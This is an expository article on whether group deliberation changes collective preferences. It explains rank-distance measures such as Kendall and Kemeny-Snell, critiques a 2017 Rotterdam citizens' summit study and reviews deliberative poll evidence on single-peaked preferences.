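# Does deliberation change group preferences? Rank-distance evidence and the rubber-stamp problem

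## What it means for discussion to change a group's ranking

Jurors, grant panels, company directors and legislators discuss their options before they decide. Political theorists use the word "deliberation" for this kind of discussion, in which members give reasons for and against the options. Whether deliberation changes the decision is an old question in the study of democracy, and it is hard to test, partly because "change" can mean several things.

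Social choice theorists, who work mostly in economics and political science, study how a rule such as majority voting turns individual preferences into a collective decision. Theorists of deliberative democracy study the discussion that comes before the decision. The two fields had little contact until the 1990s, according to List (2017) in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, a review of both. Social choice theorists usually take people's preferences as given, as Elster (1986) pointed out in *The Market and the Forum*, and leave no room for politics to change them. Theorists of deliberation see changing those preferences as much of the purpose of discussion.

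### Rankings, profiles and majorities

A preference ranking is one person's ordering of the options from most to least preferred. A profile is the list of all members' preference rankings at one moment. Suppose that a town committee of five has money for one project and must choose between a library, a park and a swimming pool. Before the meeting its profile might look like this:

| Members | First | Second | Third |
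|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | library | park | pool |
| C | park | library | pool |
| D and E | pool | park | library |

The committee needs a rule to turn this profile into a group ranking. Pairwise majority voting compares the options two at a time and counts how many members prefer each. Here the park beats the library by three to two (C, D and E against A and B), and both beat the pool by the same margin. The group ranking is therefore park, library, pool. The park is also the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option in pairwise majority votes.

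If each member voted only for their favourite, the park would come last with one vote, while the library and the pool would get two each. So "the group's ranking" means little unless we say which rule produced it.

Pairwise voting does not always produce a ranking. Suppose one member of a three-person committee ranks the options library, park, pool; another ranks them park, pool, library; and the third ranks them pool, library, park. The library then beats the park by two to one, the park beats the pool by two to one, and the pool beats the library by two to one. This majority cycle leaves the committee without a Condorcet winner. It also gives power to whoever sets the order of the votes, as List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) explain in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. If the chair puts the library against the park first, the library wins and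 then loses to the pool. If the chair starts with the park against the pool, the park wins and then loses to the library. Several studies in List's review suggest that such cycles are rare in practice, but theorists have worried about them for decades, and much of the interest in deliberation within social choice theory comes from the hope that talk might prevent them.

### Three questions about change

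People who ask whether a discussion "changed anything" may be asking whether individual members changed, whether the group's ranking changed, or whether the decision would have been different if other things had been said. These questions can have different answers.

In the earlier example of a committee of five, suppose that A and B leave the meeting preferring the pool to the park and the park to the library, while D and E leave with the opposite ranking. All four have reversed their rankings, which is the largest possible change on any measure of rank distance (how far one ordering lies from another). The group ranking is still park, library, pool, because the two pairs have swapped rankings with each other. If instead only C changes, and comes to like the library slightly better than the park, then one member's exchange of two neighbouring options is enough to make the library the group's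 first choice.

A 2000 poll in Denmark on adopting the euro came fairly close to the pattern in which individual members change their views but the group's ranking stays the same. It was a deliberative poll, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, receives balanced briefing materials, discusses the issue for a weekend and then answers the same questions again. According to Involve's *The impact of deliberation on participants’ opinions*, support for joining rose from 45% to 56% and opposition from 37% to 43%. At least a fifth of the participants changed their minds more than once, but the side that led at the start also led at the end. In an Australian poll on becoming a republic, by contrast, participants came to favour a president not directly elected by the people, an option that had not appealed to them at first.

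Neither kind of comparison settles whether the decision depended on what people said. Rubber-stamping is formal approval whose result does not depend on the discussion, so accusing a body of it is a claim about what it would have decided if the discussion had gone differently. Suppose two committees both favour the park before their meeting and approve it afterwards. Members of the first listen to an engineer's report on the site and find nothing wrong with it, but would have dropped the park if the engineer had warned that the site floods every spring. Members of the second have promised the mayor their votes and would have approved the park whatever the engineer said. Neither committee's ranking changes, but only the second is a rubber stamp. If the engineer had persuaded all of the second committee's members to prefer the library and they had kept their promise anyway, their rankings would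 have changed a good deal and the approval would still have been a formality.

List formally models deliberation as a function that takes in the profile before discussion and returns the profile after it. In the basic version, the later profile depends only on the earlier one, though List notes that a richer version could also take in members' information and reasons. Defining rubber-stamping requires something like the richer version, because the decision has to be a function of both the starting profile and what is said. The body is a rubber stamp if, for a given starting profile, its decision stays the same whatever is said.

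Even the basic version has a surprising consequence. List asks for five things:

- the function works for any starting profile;
- every member comes out with a proper ranking;
- a group that starts unanimous stays unanimous;
- members do not always ignore their own starting views;
- members' final views on any pair of options depend only on how people ranked that pair at the start.

With more than two options, only one function meets all five conditions, and under that function nobody ever changes a ranking. List does not conclude that discussion is futile. The condition about pairs is more likely the problem, since what members learn about each other's views of the pool may well affect how they compare the library with the park. But dropping that condition removes the guarantee that nobody can gain by misstating a preference during the discussion.

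### What theorists expect

The most hopeful expectation is unanimity. In Elster's simplified account of the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, people who argue in public cannot defend a proposal merely because it suits them, and in time they come to hold the public-spirited views they have had to voice, so "a rational discussion would tend to produce unanimous preferences". Elster was sympathetic but did not predict unanimity. Groups run out of time and have to vote anyway, and when everyone does agree, the cause may be conformity.

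Other theorists expect discussion to give disagreement a better structure. Miller (1992), in *Deliberative democracy and social choice*, argued that discussion tends to produce "single-peaked" preferences, meaning roughly that the options fall along one line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, likewise held that deliberation can promote the conditions under which voting gives meaningful results. In List's terms (*Two Concepts of Agreement*, 2002), the underlying idea is that people are more likely to agree on what the question is than on how to answer it. Rad and Roy, in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, call this "the received view" but think it needs qualifying.

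The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999) that discussion tends to push a group further in the direction it already leaned. For example, people who oppose the minimum wage are likely to oppose it more strongly after talking to one another. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives a numerical example. On a scale from zero to eight, a group whose median answer is six before discussion will usually settle on seven, and one that starts at three will usually settle on two.

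Sceptics expect the initial majority to win. The strongest sceptical view is that discussion hardly changes anyone's mind, which Mackie (2006), in *Does democratic deliberation change minds?*, called the "unchanging minds hypothesis". Mackie disagreed, arguing that each attitude is connected to many others, so persuasion works slowly and an observer at the meeting doesn't see it. A milder view is that members may change their minds, but the side that started ahead still finishes ahead. Sunstein (2007), in *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men*, expects that a jury leaning towards "not guilty" before it deliberates will probably acquit.

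These expectations can be compatible. In a yes-or-no choice, a group that moves further in its own direction also confirms its first majority, so Sunstein and the sceptics predict the same verdict. A group can also come to see the options as lying along a single line and then cluster towards one end of it. None of the four predictions settles whether the result depended on the discussion, because a group that ends up unanimous for the park might have been unanimous for the library if a different person had spoken.

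### Beliefs and tastes

A member who ranked the pool above the library may come to rank it below for two different reasons. The member may have learned that the pool would cost twice as much to run, which changes a belief about what the options will do but not what the member wants from public money. Or the member may now care more about reading than about swimming, which is a change in taste.

List distinguishes surface preferences from fundamental ones. A person who learns how coal and nuclear power affect the environment may switch from favouring one to favouring the other, while still preferring a clean environment to a dirty one. In classical rational choice theory, discussion can change only surface preferences, by giving people information that alters their beliefs. List thinks discussion can change real people's preferences in other ways too. It can draw their attention to something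 they knew but hadn't considered, such as a policy's effect on strangers. It can show them that their views contradict one another or have implications they dislike. It also brings them face to face with others affected by the decision, which may itself have an effect.

If members want the same thing and differ only in what they know, pooling everything they know should make them unanimous. List's example is a jury whose members all start with the same estimate of how likely the defendant is to be guilty and apply the same standard of reasonable doubt. If members want different things, agreeing on the facts will not be enough. *Two Concepts of Agreement* gives the example of a new industrial development. People may agree on exactly what it would do to the environment and still disagree about whether the economic benefits are worth it.

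Researchers cannot tell from rankings alone which kind of change has occurred. Sahrani's Amsterdam master's thesis, *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation* (2025), describes voters choosing between nuclear and solar power. If some of them believe that nuclear power is unsafe, a vote that appears to weigh steady supply against cost and building time becomes in effect a vote about safety. Sahrani's computer model therefore records both the policies each simulated voter supports and where that voter thinks the candidates stand. A researcher with real participants similarly has to ask what people think each option would do as well as how they rank it.

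### Why a comparison needs a control group

Between two questionnaires, people may change their answers because they follow the news, talk to their families, think about a question they had never considered until an interviewer raised it, or tick a different box by accident. Researchers can estimate how often this happens with a control group, whose members answer the same questions twice without taking part in the deliberation. Suppose that 30 out of 100 participants change their favourite option, and that 20 out of 100 people in the control group do so too. A researcher who looked only at the participants would credit the event with three times the effect it had. Group rankings have the same problem, since a single careless answer from C can change the winner in the committee of five.

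The comparison is most convincing when people are randomly assigned to deliberate. People who accept an invitation to spend a weekend discussing politics may be readier to change their minds than people who decline, so using decliners as the control group could overstate the event's effect. Only some deliberative polls have had a control group. America in One Room, a deliberative poll of American voters, had one, and Sahrani reports no significant change in its scores on an ideological scale. That makes it more plausible that the event caused the movement among participants. But the event also included briefing papers and expert panels, so the discussion may have caused only part of that movement.

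A further difficulty in legislatures is that the options themselves may change during deliberation. Fishkin and Luskin (2005) observe that when politicians change position on a bill, it is often because negotiation has altered its details or context. A legislator who opposed the first draft and votes for the fifth may still have the same preferences.

A control group also lets researchers compare the discussion with only one alternative, which is no discussion. If participants and controls choose the same option, the event probably made no difference to the result on that occasion. The participants might still have chosen differently after hearing other arguments, and a researcher would have to compare groups that heard different things to find out.

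## Measuring the change with rank distances: the Rotterdam citizens' summit of 2017

To compare people's rankings before and after a discussion, researchers need a measure of how far apart two rankings are. Several measures exist, and they differ in how they handle ties and how much weight they give to large changes.

The committee from the earlier example is choosing between a library, a park and a pool, now labelled A, B and C. ABC is the ranking that puts the library first and the pool last.

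### Reversed pairs and places moved

The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs of options that they put in opposite order. ABC and BAC differ only in the order of A and B, so the distance between them is 1. ABC and CBA put all three pairs in opposite order, so the distance is 3. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring options that turns one ranking into the other. ABC becomes CBA in three swaps, by way of BAC and BCA.

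The largest possible distance grows with the number of options. It is 3 with three options, 6 with four and 45 with ten. Kendall's tau puts all of these on one scale. If two rankings of m options put K pairs in opposite order, then

tau = 1 − 4K / (m(m − 1)).

Tau is 1 when the rankings are the same, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they disagree on exactly half of the pairs. For ABC and BAC it is 1 − 4/6, or about 0.33. One swap looks drastic here only because there are so few options; with ten options it would leave tau at about 0.96. (The same formula works for people placed along an opinion scale instead of options in a ranking, which is how *Beyond Polarization* (2026) uses it.)

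Spearman's footrule adds up how many places each option has moved. Between ABC and BAC, A and B have each moved one place and C has not moved, so the footrule is 2. For a full reversal, from ABC to CBA, it is 4. Diaconis and Graham proved that the footrule is never smaller than the Kendall distance and never more than twice as large, a result that *Partial order similarity based on mutual information* (2016) cites. Within those limits, the two measures can differ on whether one change is larger than another. If A falls from first place to last and B stays ahead of C, ABC becomes BCA. The footrule is then 4, the same as for a full reversal, but the Kendall distance is 2, compared with 3 for a full reversal.

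### What to do with ties

Some people are indifferent between the park and the pool. Even when every member has a strict ranking, the group's ranking may contain ties, for instance when four members split two against two. The Kendall distance as defined above doesn't cover pairs that are tied in one ranking but ordered in the other.

One remedy is to penalize pairs that are tied in only one ranking. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019), which compares rankings of strategies, counts a reversed pair as 1, a pair tied in only one ranking as p, and a pair tied in both as 0, with p set at one half. If p were smaller, the distance from AB to a tie plus the distance from the tie to BA would be less than the direct distance from AB to BA, which should never happen with a distance measure.

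The Kemeny-Snell distance measures the same thing in half-flips. One half-flip turns two neighbouring options into a tie, and another separates them in the opposite order, so a full swap counts as 2. The distance between ABC and CBA is 6. Some authors halve the Kemeny-Snell distance when they rule out ties, which makes it equal to the Kendall distance, so readers comparing studies need to check which unit each one uses.

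Kendall's tau also needs a correction, because it is undefined when someone ties every option. *Accurate algorithms for identifying the median ranking* (Amodio, D'Ambrosio and Siciliano, 2015) gives a version for ties that scores each pair of options as 1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. If someone ties everything, all of that person's scores are zero and the formula divides zero by zero. Emond and Mason solved this in 2002 by scoring a tie as 1 instead of 0. Their coefficient, tau-x, is always defined and equals the ordinary tau when there are no ties. It is also a rescaled Kemeny-Snell distance, with tau-x = 1 − 2d / (m(m − 1)), where d is the distance and m is the number of options.

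The Cook-Seiford distance, like the footrule, adds up differences in position. Cook and Seiford (1978), in *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation*, derived it from their own axioms for rankings without ties, and the 1982 paper *Priority Ranking and Consensus Formation: The Case of Ties* addressed the same problem for rankings with ties. A common convention gives tied options the average of the places they share, so if B and C tie behind A, both have position 2.5.

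Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object that the Kemeny-Snell distance can count one change twice. Suppose a member ranks A first, with B and C tied behind it, then moves to a three-way tie. The Kemeny-Snell distance is 2, because A has lost its lead over both B and C. But someone who keeps B and C tied cannot raise one of them to A's level without the other. Duddy and Piggins count this as a single step, since no other ranking lies between the two. On their measure, moving from ABC to CBA takes four steps: B and C tie behind A, all three tie, C moves ahead of a tied A and B, and B moves ahead of A. If ties are not allowed, that route is unavailable, and the Duddy-Piggins distance equals the Kendall distance.

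| Measure | ABC and BAC | ABC and CBA | ABC and "A first, B and C tied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall distance | 1 | 3 | 0.5, with a penalty of one half |
| Kendall's tau | 0.33 | −1 | 0.82, or 0.67 for tau-x |
| Spearman's footrule | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Kemeny-Snell distance | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Cook-Seiford distance | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Duddy-Piggins distance | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The maxima of 6, 4 and 4 for the last three distances match those given for three options in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy. Their paper uses the distances to define how simulated members update their preferences.

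### Why Kemeny's axioms matter

With so many measures available, a researcher could pick whichever makes a discussion look most effective. Kemeny's answer in 1959 was to list the properties that any reasonable distance between rankings should have, and then to ask which distances have them. Can and Storcken (2013), in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance*, count five conditions:

- the measure is a proper distance, which is zero only between identical rankings, is the same in both directions and never gets shorter by a detour;
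- if one ranking lies between two others, the distances along the way add up to the whole (betweenness);
- renaming the options makes no difference;
- options that both rankings place identically at the top or the bottom do not affect the distance;
- the smallest distance above zero is 1.

Only the Kemeny-Snell distance meets all five conditions. Can and Storcken showed that the one about identical tops and bottoms is unnecessary because it follows from the others.

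Can and Storcken's proof relies heavily on betweenness, as one part of it shows. ABC can turn into CBA by two routes of three swaps each. One route swaps the top pair, then the bottom pair, then the top pair again. The other swaps the bottom pair, then the top, then the bottom. Every ranking on either route lies between ABC and CBA, so by betweenness both routes must add up to the same total distance. Two top swaps and one bottom swap therefore add up to the same distance as one top swap and two bottom swaps, so a top swap and a bottom swap must count equally. Anyone who thinks that a change of favourite should count for more than a change in last place has to give up one of the axioms.

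Duddy and Piggins give up betweenness, which requires that when one ranking lies between two others, its distances to them add up to the distance between those two. BAC lies between ABC and CBA because it agrees with at least one of them on every pair. On their measure, ABC is 2 from BAC and BAC is 4 from CBA, so betweenness would require ABC to be 6 from CBA, but it is only 4. The Cook-Seiford distance gives the same three numbers, so it violates betweenness too.

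The choice of distance measure can affect which compromise is closest to the group's judgments overall. In one of Duddy and Piggins's examples, seven people judge two claims and also whether both are true. Two people accept both claims, two accept only the first, and three accept only the second. The Kemeny-Snell distance counts every disagreement separately, and by that measure the closest judgment to the seven is that only the second claim is true. By Duddy and Piggins's measure, the closest is that both claims are true. When members rank without ties, though, their objection to counting every disagreement separately matters little, and the Kendall distance is enough.

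### Three comparisons

A rank distance measures how much two rankings differ, and a group discussion provides several pairs to compare. Researchers can compare each member's rankings before and after the discussion to measure how much individuals changed. They can compare members' rankings with one another, before and again after, to measure whether the group came to agree more. They can also compare the group's ranking before the discussion with its ranking after.

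If three members of a committee of five rank ABC and two rank BAC, the group ranking by pairwise majority is ABC. If two of the ABC members and both BAC members swap A and B during the meeting, four people have each moved by a Kendall distance of 1, so the mean individual distance is 0.8. But the committee again has three members who rank ABC and two who rank BAC, so the group ranking is unchanged. If instead only one ABC member swaps A and B, the mean individual distance is 0.2, but the group ranking changes to BAC.

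Researchers often measure agreement among members using the median ranking, the ranking with the smallest average distance to the members' rankings. This committee's median at the start is ABC, at an average distance of 0.4. When pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, as they do here, that ranking is also the median, because siding with the majority on each pair leaves the fewest members in disagreement. A median exists even when majorities form a cycle, but it may not be unique. If three people rank ABC, BCA and CAB, each of their rankings is a median.

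The table adds two more cases. In one, both members who ranked the options BAC switch to ABC. In the other, all five members move the pool from last place to first without changing their order of the library and the park.

| What changes | Mean individual distance | Average distance to the median, before and after | Group ranking, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ABC members and both BAC members swap A and B | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | ABC, ABC |
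| One ABC member swaps A and B | 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4 | ABC, BAC |
| Both BAC members swap A and B | 0.4 | 0.4, 0 | ABC, ABC |
| All five move C to the top | 2 | 0.4, 0.4 | ABC, CAB |

Agreement rises only when the BAC members come to agree with the others, and in that case the group's decision stays the same. Agreement does not change at all in the meeting that changed everyone's mind about the pool.

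### The summit in Rotterdam

In *Group proximity and mutual understanding*, Pigmans, Dignum and Doorn (2019) used the median ranking to study a citizens' summit. After a series of terrorist attacks in Paris, the mayor of Rotterdam wanted residents to discuss how to keep the city stable. The city council and a local organisation, Lokaal, invited 5,500 randomly chosen people from across the neighbourhoods, and 1,145 responded. The summit, held on 1 July 2017, was meant to help people understand one another better and to formulate policy challenges for the city, so nobody had to reach a decision that day.

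Participants had chosen one of five topics when they registered: education and upbringing, social media, living together in the neighbourhood, identity, or radicalisation. They sat in groups of up to ten, each with a trained chair. Each group first agreed on a question to answer. Then, in an 80-minute session, it proposed four realistic solutions and set out arguments for and against each. The members then ranked the solutions individually and in secret. Next they named the values that mattered for each solution, such as equality or safety, and discussed why they had named them. Finally, they ranked the same four solutions again.

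Pigmans and colleagues obtained complete data from 61 groups, with an average of six members. For each group they found the median of the first rankings and the median of the second. This is easy with four options, because there are only 24 possible rankings, or 75 if ties are allowed. It gets harder as the number of options grows, and Amodio and colleagues describe Emond and Mason's method as practical for at most about 20.

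They then calculated what they call group proximity. Four options make six pairs, and reversing a pair takes two half-flips, so the largest possible Kemeny-Snell distance is 12 half-flips. If members are on average x half-flips away from their group's median ranking, the group proximity is

1 − x/6.

This is the average tau-x between the members' rankings and the group's median ranking. It equals 1 if everyone has the same ranking, and about 0.67 if members are on average one full swap away from the median.

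| Groups | Number of groups | First ranking | Second ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Five members or fewer | 19 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Seven members or more | 25 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Education and upbringing | 12 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Social media | 11 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Living together in the neighbourhood | 10 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Identity | 12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Radicalisation | 16 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

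(The text of the article exchanges the figures for identity and living together; the ones here follow its table.)

Measured in swaps, the overall change is tiny. Members' average distance from the median fell from 1.17 swaps (a proximity of 0.61) to 1.11 (0.63), or by about one swap for every 17 people. In the larger groups it fell by about one swap for every five people, and as far as the rounded figures show, those groups account for all of the overall rise in proximity. Some groups moved closer together and others moved apart, which the averages don't show. Only three of the 16 radicalisation groups moved apart, each slightly, while two of the identity groups moved apart by 0.28 and 0.33, or nearly a full swap per member.

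Of the 380 people who completed the survey at the end of the day, 72% said they had gained more understanding of other people's perspectives, and none said they had less. By the article's percentages, about 81% of respondents whose group had moved apart reported more understanding, compared with 64% of those whose group had moved together. This fits the idea that people can come to see why others disagree without disagreeing any less. But the evidence is weak, because the survey asked for people's own impressions after a long day that the organisers had designed to produce understanding, and 230 of the 610 people who filled in a ranking did not complete the survey.

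### Did the discussion cause the change?

Pigmans and colleagues write that the discussion of values "seems to have a clear impact" in large groups. They suggest that a structured procedure helps more when many people need a turn to speak. The rankings alone do not establish this, though it may be right.

The study had no control group, so we can't know how much the rankings would have shifted without deliberation. This matters more than usual because participants had to rank the solutions without ties, a rule Pigmans and colleagues set to make people choose and reflect. A person who is indifferent between two neighbouring solutions will order them more or less at random each time, and so will swap them about half the time without having changed their mind. Each such person therefore adds half a swap on average, in a study where the average distance to the median fell by 0.06 swaps. Random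 swaps may cancel out across a group, but they may also produce a small rise or fall in proximity. People may also have ranked more carefully the second time, which would tend to bring similar-minded members closer together without any persuasion.

The timing of the first ranking, by contrast, could hide changes in preferences, because the members had already heard the arguments for and against every solution. Pigmans and colleagues had a good reason for this, since people cannot sensibly rank proposals they do not understand. But if the arguments changed anyone's mind, they did so before the measurement began. The study can therefore show at most what a discussion of values adds to a discussion of arguments. The whole day may have changed people's preferences much more, or the discussion of values may have reversed some of the changes the arguments caused.

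Group proximity is also easy to misread. It cannot fall below zero, although Pigmans and colleagues describe it as running from −1 to 1 and note that every group scored above zero. For members who rank without ties, the average distance to any ranking and the average distance to its reverse add up to 12 half-flips, so one of the two is at most 6, and the median is at least as close as that. Small groups also tend to score higher by chance. If two people ranked four options at random, their expected proximity would be 0.5, because the median can lie between their rankings, while a very large group ranking at random would score close to zero. This effect explains part of the gap between 0.69 in small groups and 0.54 in large ones. It does not explain the rise within the large groups, but the article gives no margin of error for that rise, which is one of several comparisons by size and topic.

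Most importantly, proximity does not register a change that all members of a group make together. If every member of a Rotterdam group had moved the same solution from last place to first, the group would have counted as "unchanged". Pigmans and colleagues nevertheless describe the unchanged groups as ones whose members kept their rankings and "were confirmed in their ideas". The data for a better test exist, because the software linked each person's two rankings and used points for each place to calculate each group's combined ranking before and after discussion, which it showed to the group. But the article reports neither how far individuals moved nor how many groups ended up with a different ranking or favourite.

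### What a study of this kind should report

A study that collects rankings twice should report the average distance between members' earlier and later rankings, the average distance to the median at both times, and the group ranking at both times under a stated rule. All three come from the same answers, so they require no extra data. Collecting rankings on arrival, after the arguments and at the end also helps readers see which part of the event went with which change.

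The same figures, including the group ranking, are needed for a control group, because accidental changes alone can tip a close vote. Suppose a committee has three ABC members and two BAC members, and each has a one-in-ten chance of accidentally swapping A and B when asked again. The mean individual distance will average only 0.1, but the group ranking will change about 22% of the time. A researcher who found that a fifth of such committees reversed their decision after a discussion would therefore have no evidence that the discussion had an effect. For the Rotterdam groups, researchers could have made the comparison by drawing artificial groups of the same sizes from people who had ranked the same solutions twice without the discussion of values.

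A rank distance also leaves out the direction of change. Ertemel (2026), in *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation*, offers a way to use that direction. Ertemel models one person who already knows the facts and whose attention deliberation draws to one kind of consequence, such as long-run effects. If two options swap places in that person's ranking, the one that moves ahead must be the one that does better on that kind of consequence. The better option may still stay behind, because the person may care more about something else. But a swap in the other direction would count against the idea that the shift in attention caused the change.

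Suppose a member ranks ABC, and a discussion then draws attention to running costs, which are lowest for the park, higher for the library and highest for the pool. The member may move to BAC, because the park is cheaper to run than the library. The model rules out a move to ACB, which would put the expensive pool ahead of the park. Both moves have a Kendall distance of 1. In Rotterdam, where groups wrote down which values they associated with each solution, researchers could have asked people to rank the solutions on those values and then checked whether the swaps in their preferences matched those rankings. The test would be less clear if the discussion also taught people something new about the solutions, because Ertemel's model holds information fixed.

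BAC and ACB also raise the question of whether a swap at the top should count for more. *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff* (Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers, 2025) adapts an example from Nishimura and Ok in which a professor ranks three job candidates ABC. The department is considering the rankings BAC and ACB, and will hire the highest-ranked candidate who is available. Both rankings are the same Kemeny distance from the professor's. But if all three candidates are available, or only A and B, the department hires A under ACB and B under BAC, so the professor does better with ACB. BAC is better for the professor only if B and C are available and A is not.

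A change at the top of a ranking matters more than one at the bottom when a group will carry out only its first choice. The difference is smaller when the group is drawing up a list of priorities and may fund several of them. Can and Storcken proved that no measure can give more weight to the top if it keeps betweenness and ignores the names of the options. The simplest course is therefore to leave the distance as it is and also report how many members and how many groups changed their first choice.

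## Thirteen issues in deliberative polls

In some deliberative polls, participants ranked the same options before and after the event, so researchers can work out which option would have won a majority vote each time. The Rotterdam article lacks this comparison of the group's favourite before and after discussion.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, began developing deliberative polling in the late 1980s and ran the first poll in the United Kingdom in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). His group, the Deliberative Democracy Lab (2025), counted 160 earlier projects in the same format.

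### How a deliberative poll works

As in the Danish poll on the euro, a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after reading balanced briefing material and spending a weekend in discussion. The organisers randomly assign participants to small groups. Between small-group discussions, all the participants meet to put their groups' questions to panels of experts and policymakers who disagree with one another. The moderators try to make sure that everyone speaks and nobody dominates, and they do not steer the groups towards any option or towards consensus.

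The measured effect includes the reading, the panels, talk over meals, and any conversations with friends and family since the first survey. The researchers themselves calculate any group ranking from individual questionnaires.

### Eight new winners

List and colleagues used nine polls that asked people to rank three to five options, on thirteen issues in all. Six Texas electricity companies commissioned polls on how to meet demand for power, and three of these also asked about broader goals, such as keeping costs low or protecting the environment. The other polls covered Australia's head of state, the future of the British monarchy and two local issues in New Haven: the level of passenger service at the airport, and whether neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants.

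The Condorcet winner changed on eight of the thirteen issues. In three of the six Texas polls, energy conservation replaced wind and solar power as the majority's choice. In one of these polls, SWEPCO's, the number of people who ranked wind and solar first fell from 103 to 65, while the number who ranked conservation first rose from 25 to 115. In New Haven, voluntary agreements between towns overtook state incentives for sharing revenue.

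Australia provides the best evidence that the event caused the change. At the start, 170 participants most wanted a directly elected president and 69 most wanted one appointed by parliament. By the end, the numbers were 67 and 209. List and colleagues compare the participants with 227 people who answered the first survey but did not deliberate. When these people were re-interviewed, a directly elected president was still their Condorcet winner, as it was in a fresh sample of 3,439 Australians surveyed just after the referendum. People who stayed away make an imperfect control group, but both comparison groups had lived through the same campaign as the participants.

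### Putting the options on one line

List and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether deliberation brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. In their energy example, coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. The options therefore lie on a line with coal at one end, gas in the middle and wind at the other. Someone who cares most about the environment will rank them wind, gas, coal, and someone who cares most about the price will rank them in the reverse order. People in between will put gas first and either of the others second.

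A profile is single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line like this so that every member likes them less the further they are, in either direction, from that member's favourite. With gas in the middle, this excludes only the two rankings that put gas last. For example, a person who ranks coal first, wind second and gas last prefers both ends of the line to the middle.

Single-peaked profiles cannot produce majority cycles. Suppose an odd number of members stand in the order of their favourites along the line. The middle member's favourite beats any option to its left, because it is preferred by that member and everyone further right, who together form a majority. The same reasoning applies to options on its right. In the five-person town committee, the park won this way, on a line running from the library through the park to the pool. In the three-person committee with the majority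 cycle, each option was somebody's last choice, so none could go in the middle.

Discussion is supposed to produce this pattern in three steps. Participants first come to see the choice in terms of the same dimension, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn enough about the options to place them in the same order along that dimension. Finally, each participant decides how much the environment is worth, picks a favourite on that basis and ranks the other options by their distance from it. List calls agreement on the dimension "meta-agreement". People may go through these steps without noticing, or by thinking on their own.

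### How close a group comes

In a large group, somebody will almost always have a ranking that doesn't fit. List and colleagues therefore measure proximity to single-peakedness,

S = m/n,

where n is the number of members and m is the size of the largest subgroup whose rankings are all single-peaked on one common line. S is 1 if everyone fits. In the three-person committee with the cycle, any two members fit on some line but all three never do, so S is 2/3.

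With k options and no ties, S cannot fall below

2^(k−1) / k!

which is 2/3 for three options, 1/3 for four and 2/15 for five. To see why, take any line and build a ranking that fits it, starting from the bottom. The last place must go to one of the two ends of the line, the next-to-last place to one of the two ends of what remains, and so on, which gives 2^(k−1) rankings out of a possible k!. By symmetry, each ranking also fits that same share of all possible lines. The average line therefore fits that share of the members, and the best line fits at least as many.

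With three options, a strict ranking fits the line unless it puts the middle option last. The researcher chooses as the middle the option that the fewest members rank last, and S is the share of members who do not rank that option last.

A higher S makes a cycle less likely, as List and colleagues confirmed with a million randomly generated profiles. How much this matters depends on how common cycles would otherwise be. According to an earlier version of their article, if every possible ranking were equally likely, a very large group would lack a Condorcet winner about 9% of the time with three options, 25% with five and 37% with seven. Real preferences are usually less scattered. All thirteen issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after deliberation, so deliberation did not produce a winner where there had been none. But List and colleagues claim that deliberation would make cycles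 less likely across a wide range of circumstances.

### The results

List and colleagues expected deliberation to matter less on issues the public had already discussed a good deal. They grouped the issues by salience, or how much public attention each had received.

| Issue | Salience | Options | New Condorcet winner | S before | S after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity policy, SWEPCO | low | 4 | yes | 0.405 | 0.556 |
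| Electricity policy, CPL | low | 4 | yes | 0.389 | 0.519 |
| Electricity policy, WTU | low | 4 | no | 0.374 | 0.496 |
| Electricity policy, Entergy | low | 4 | yes | 0.640 | 0.691 |
| Electricity policy, HL&P | low | 4 | no | 0.521 | 0.677 |
| Electricity policy, SPS | low | 4 | no | 0.559 | 0.649 |
| Revenue sharing, New Haven | low | 4 | yes | 0.515 | 0.803 |
| Electricity goals, SWEPCO | moderate | 5 | yes | 0.237 | 0.362 |
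| Electricity goals, CPL | moderate | 4 | yes | 0.444 | 0.579 |
| Electricity goals, WTU | moderate | 5 | yes | 0.243 | 0.330 |
| Airport, New Haven | high | 3 | no | 0.773 | 0.811 |
| Australian head of state | high | 3 | yes | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| British monarchy | high | 3 | no | 0.651 | 0.647 |

(The British figures are slightly below 2/3 because some people ranked options as equal.)

S rose by 0.101 on average, so about ten more people in every hundred fitted the best line. The average change was 0.141 for low-salience issues, 0.116 for moderate-salience issues and −0.006 for high-salience issues. S rose most on revenue sharing in New Haven, where the options run naturally from no sharing to compulsory sharing.

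Ten of the issues had enough factual questions to divide participants by how much they knew at the end. S rose by 0.147 in the more knowledgeable half and by 0.052 in the less knowledgeable half. On the high-salience issues, it rose by 0.081 in the more knowledgeable half but fell by 0.106 in the other. For Australia, for example, the best line had the directly elected president in the middle before deliberation and the appointed president in the middle afterwards. Many of the less knowledgeable participants' rankings still fitted the old line, and S in that half fell from 0.860 to 0.682.

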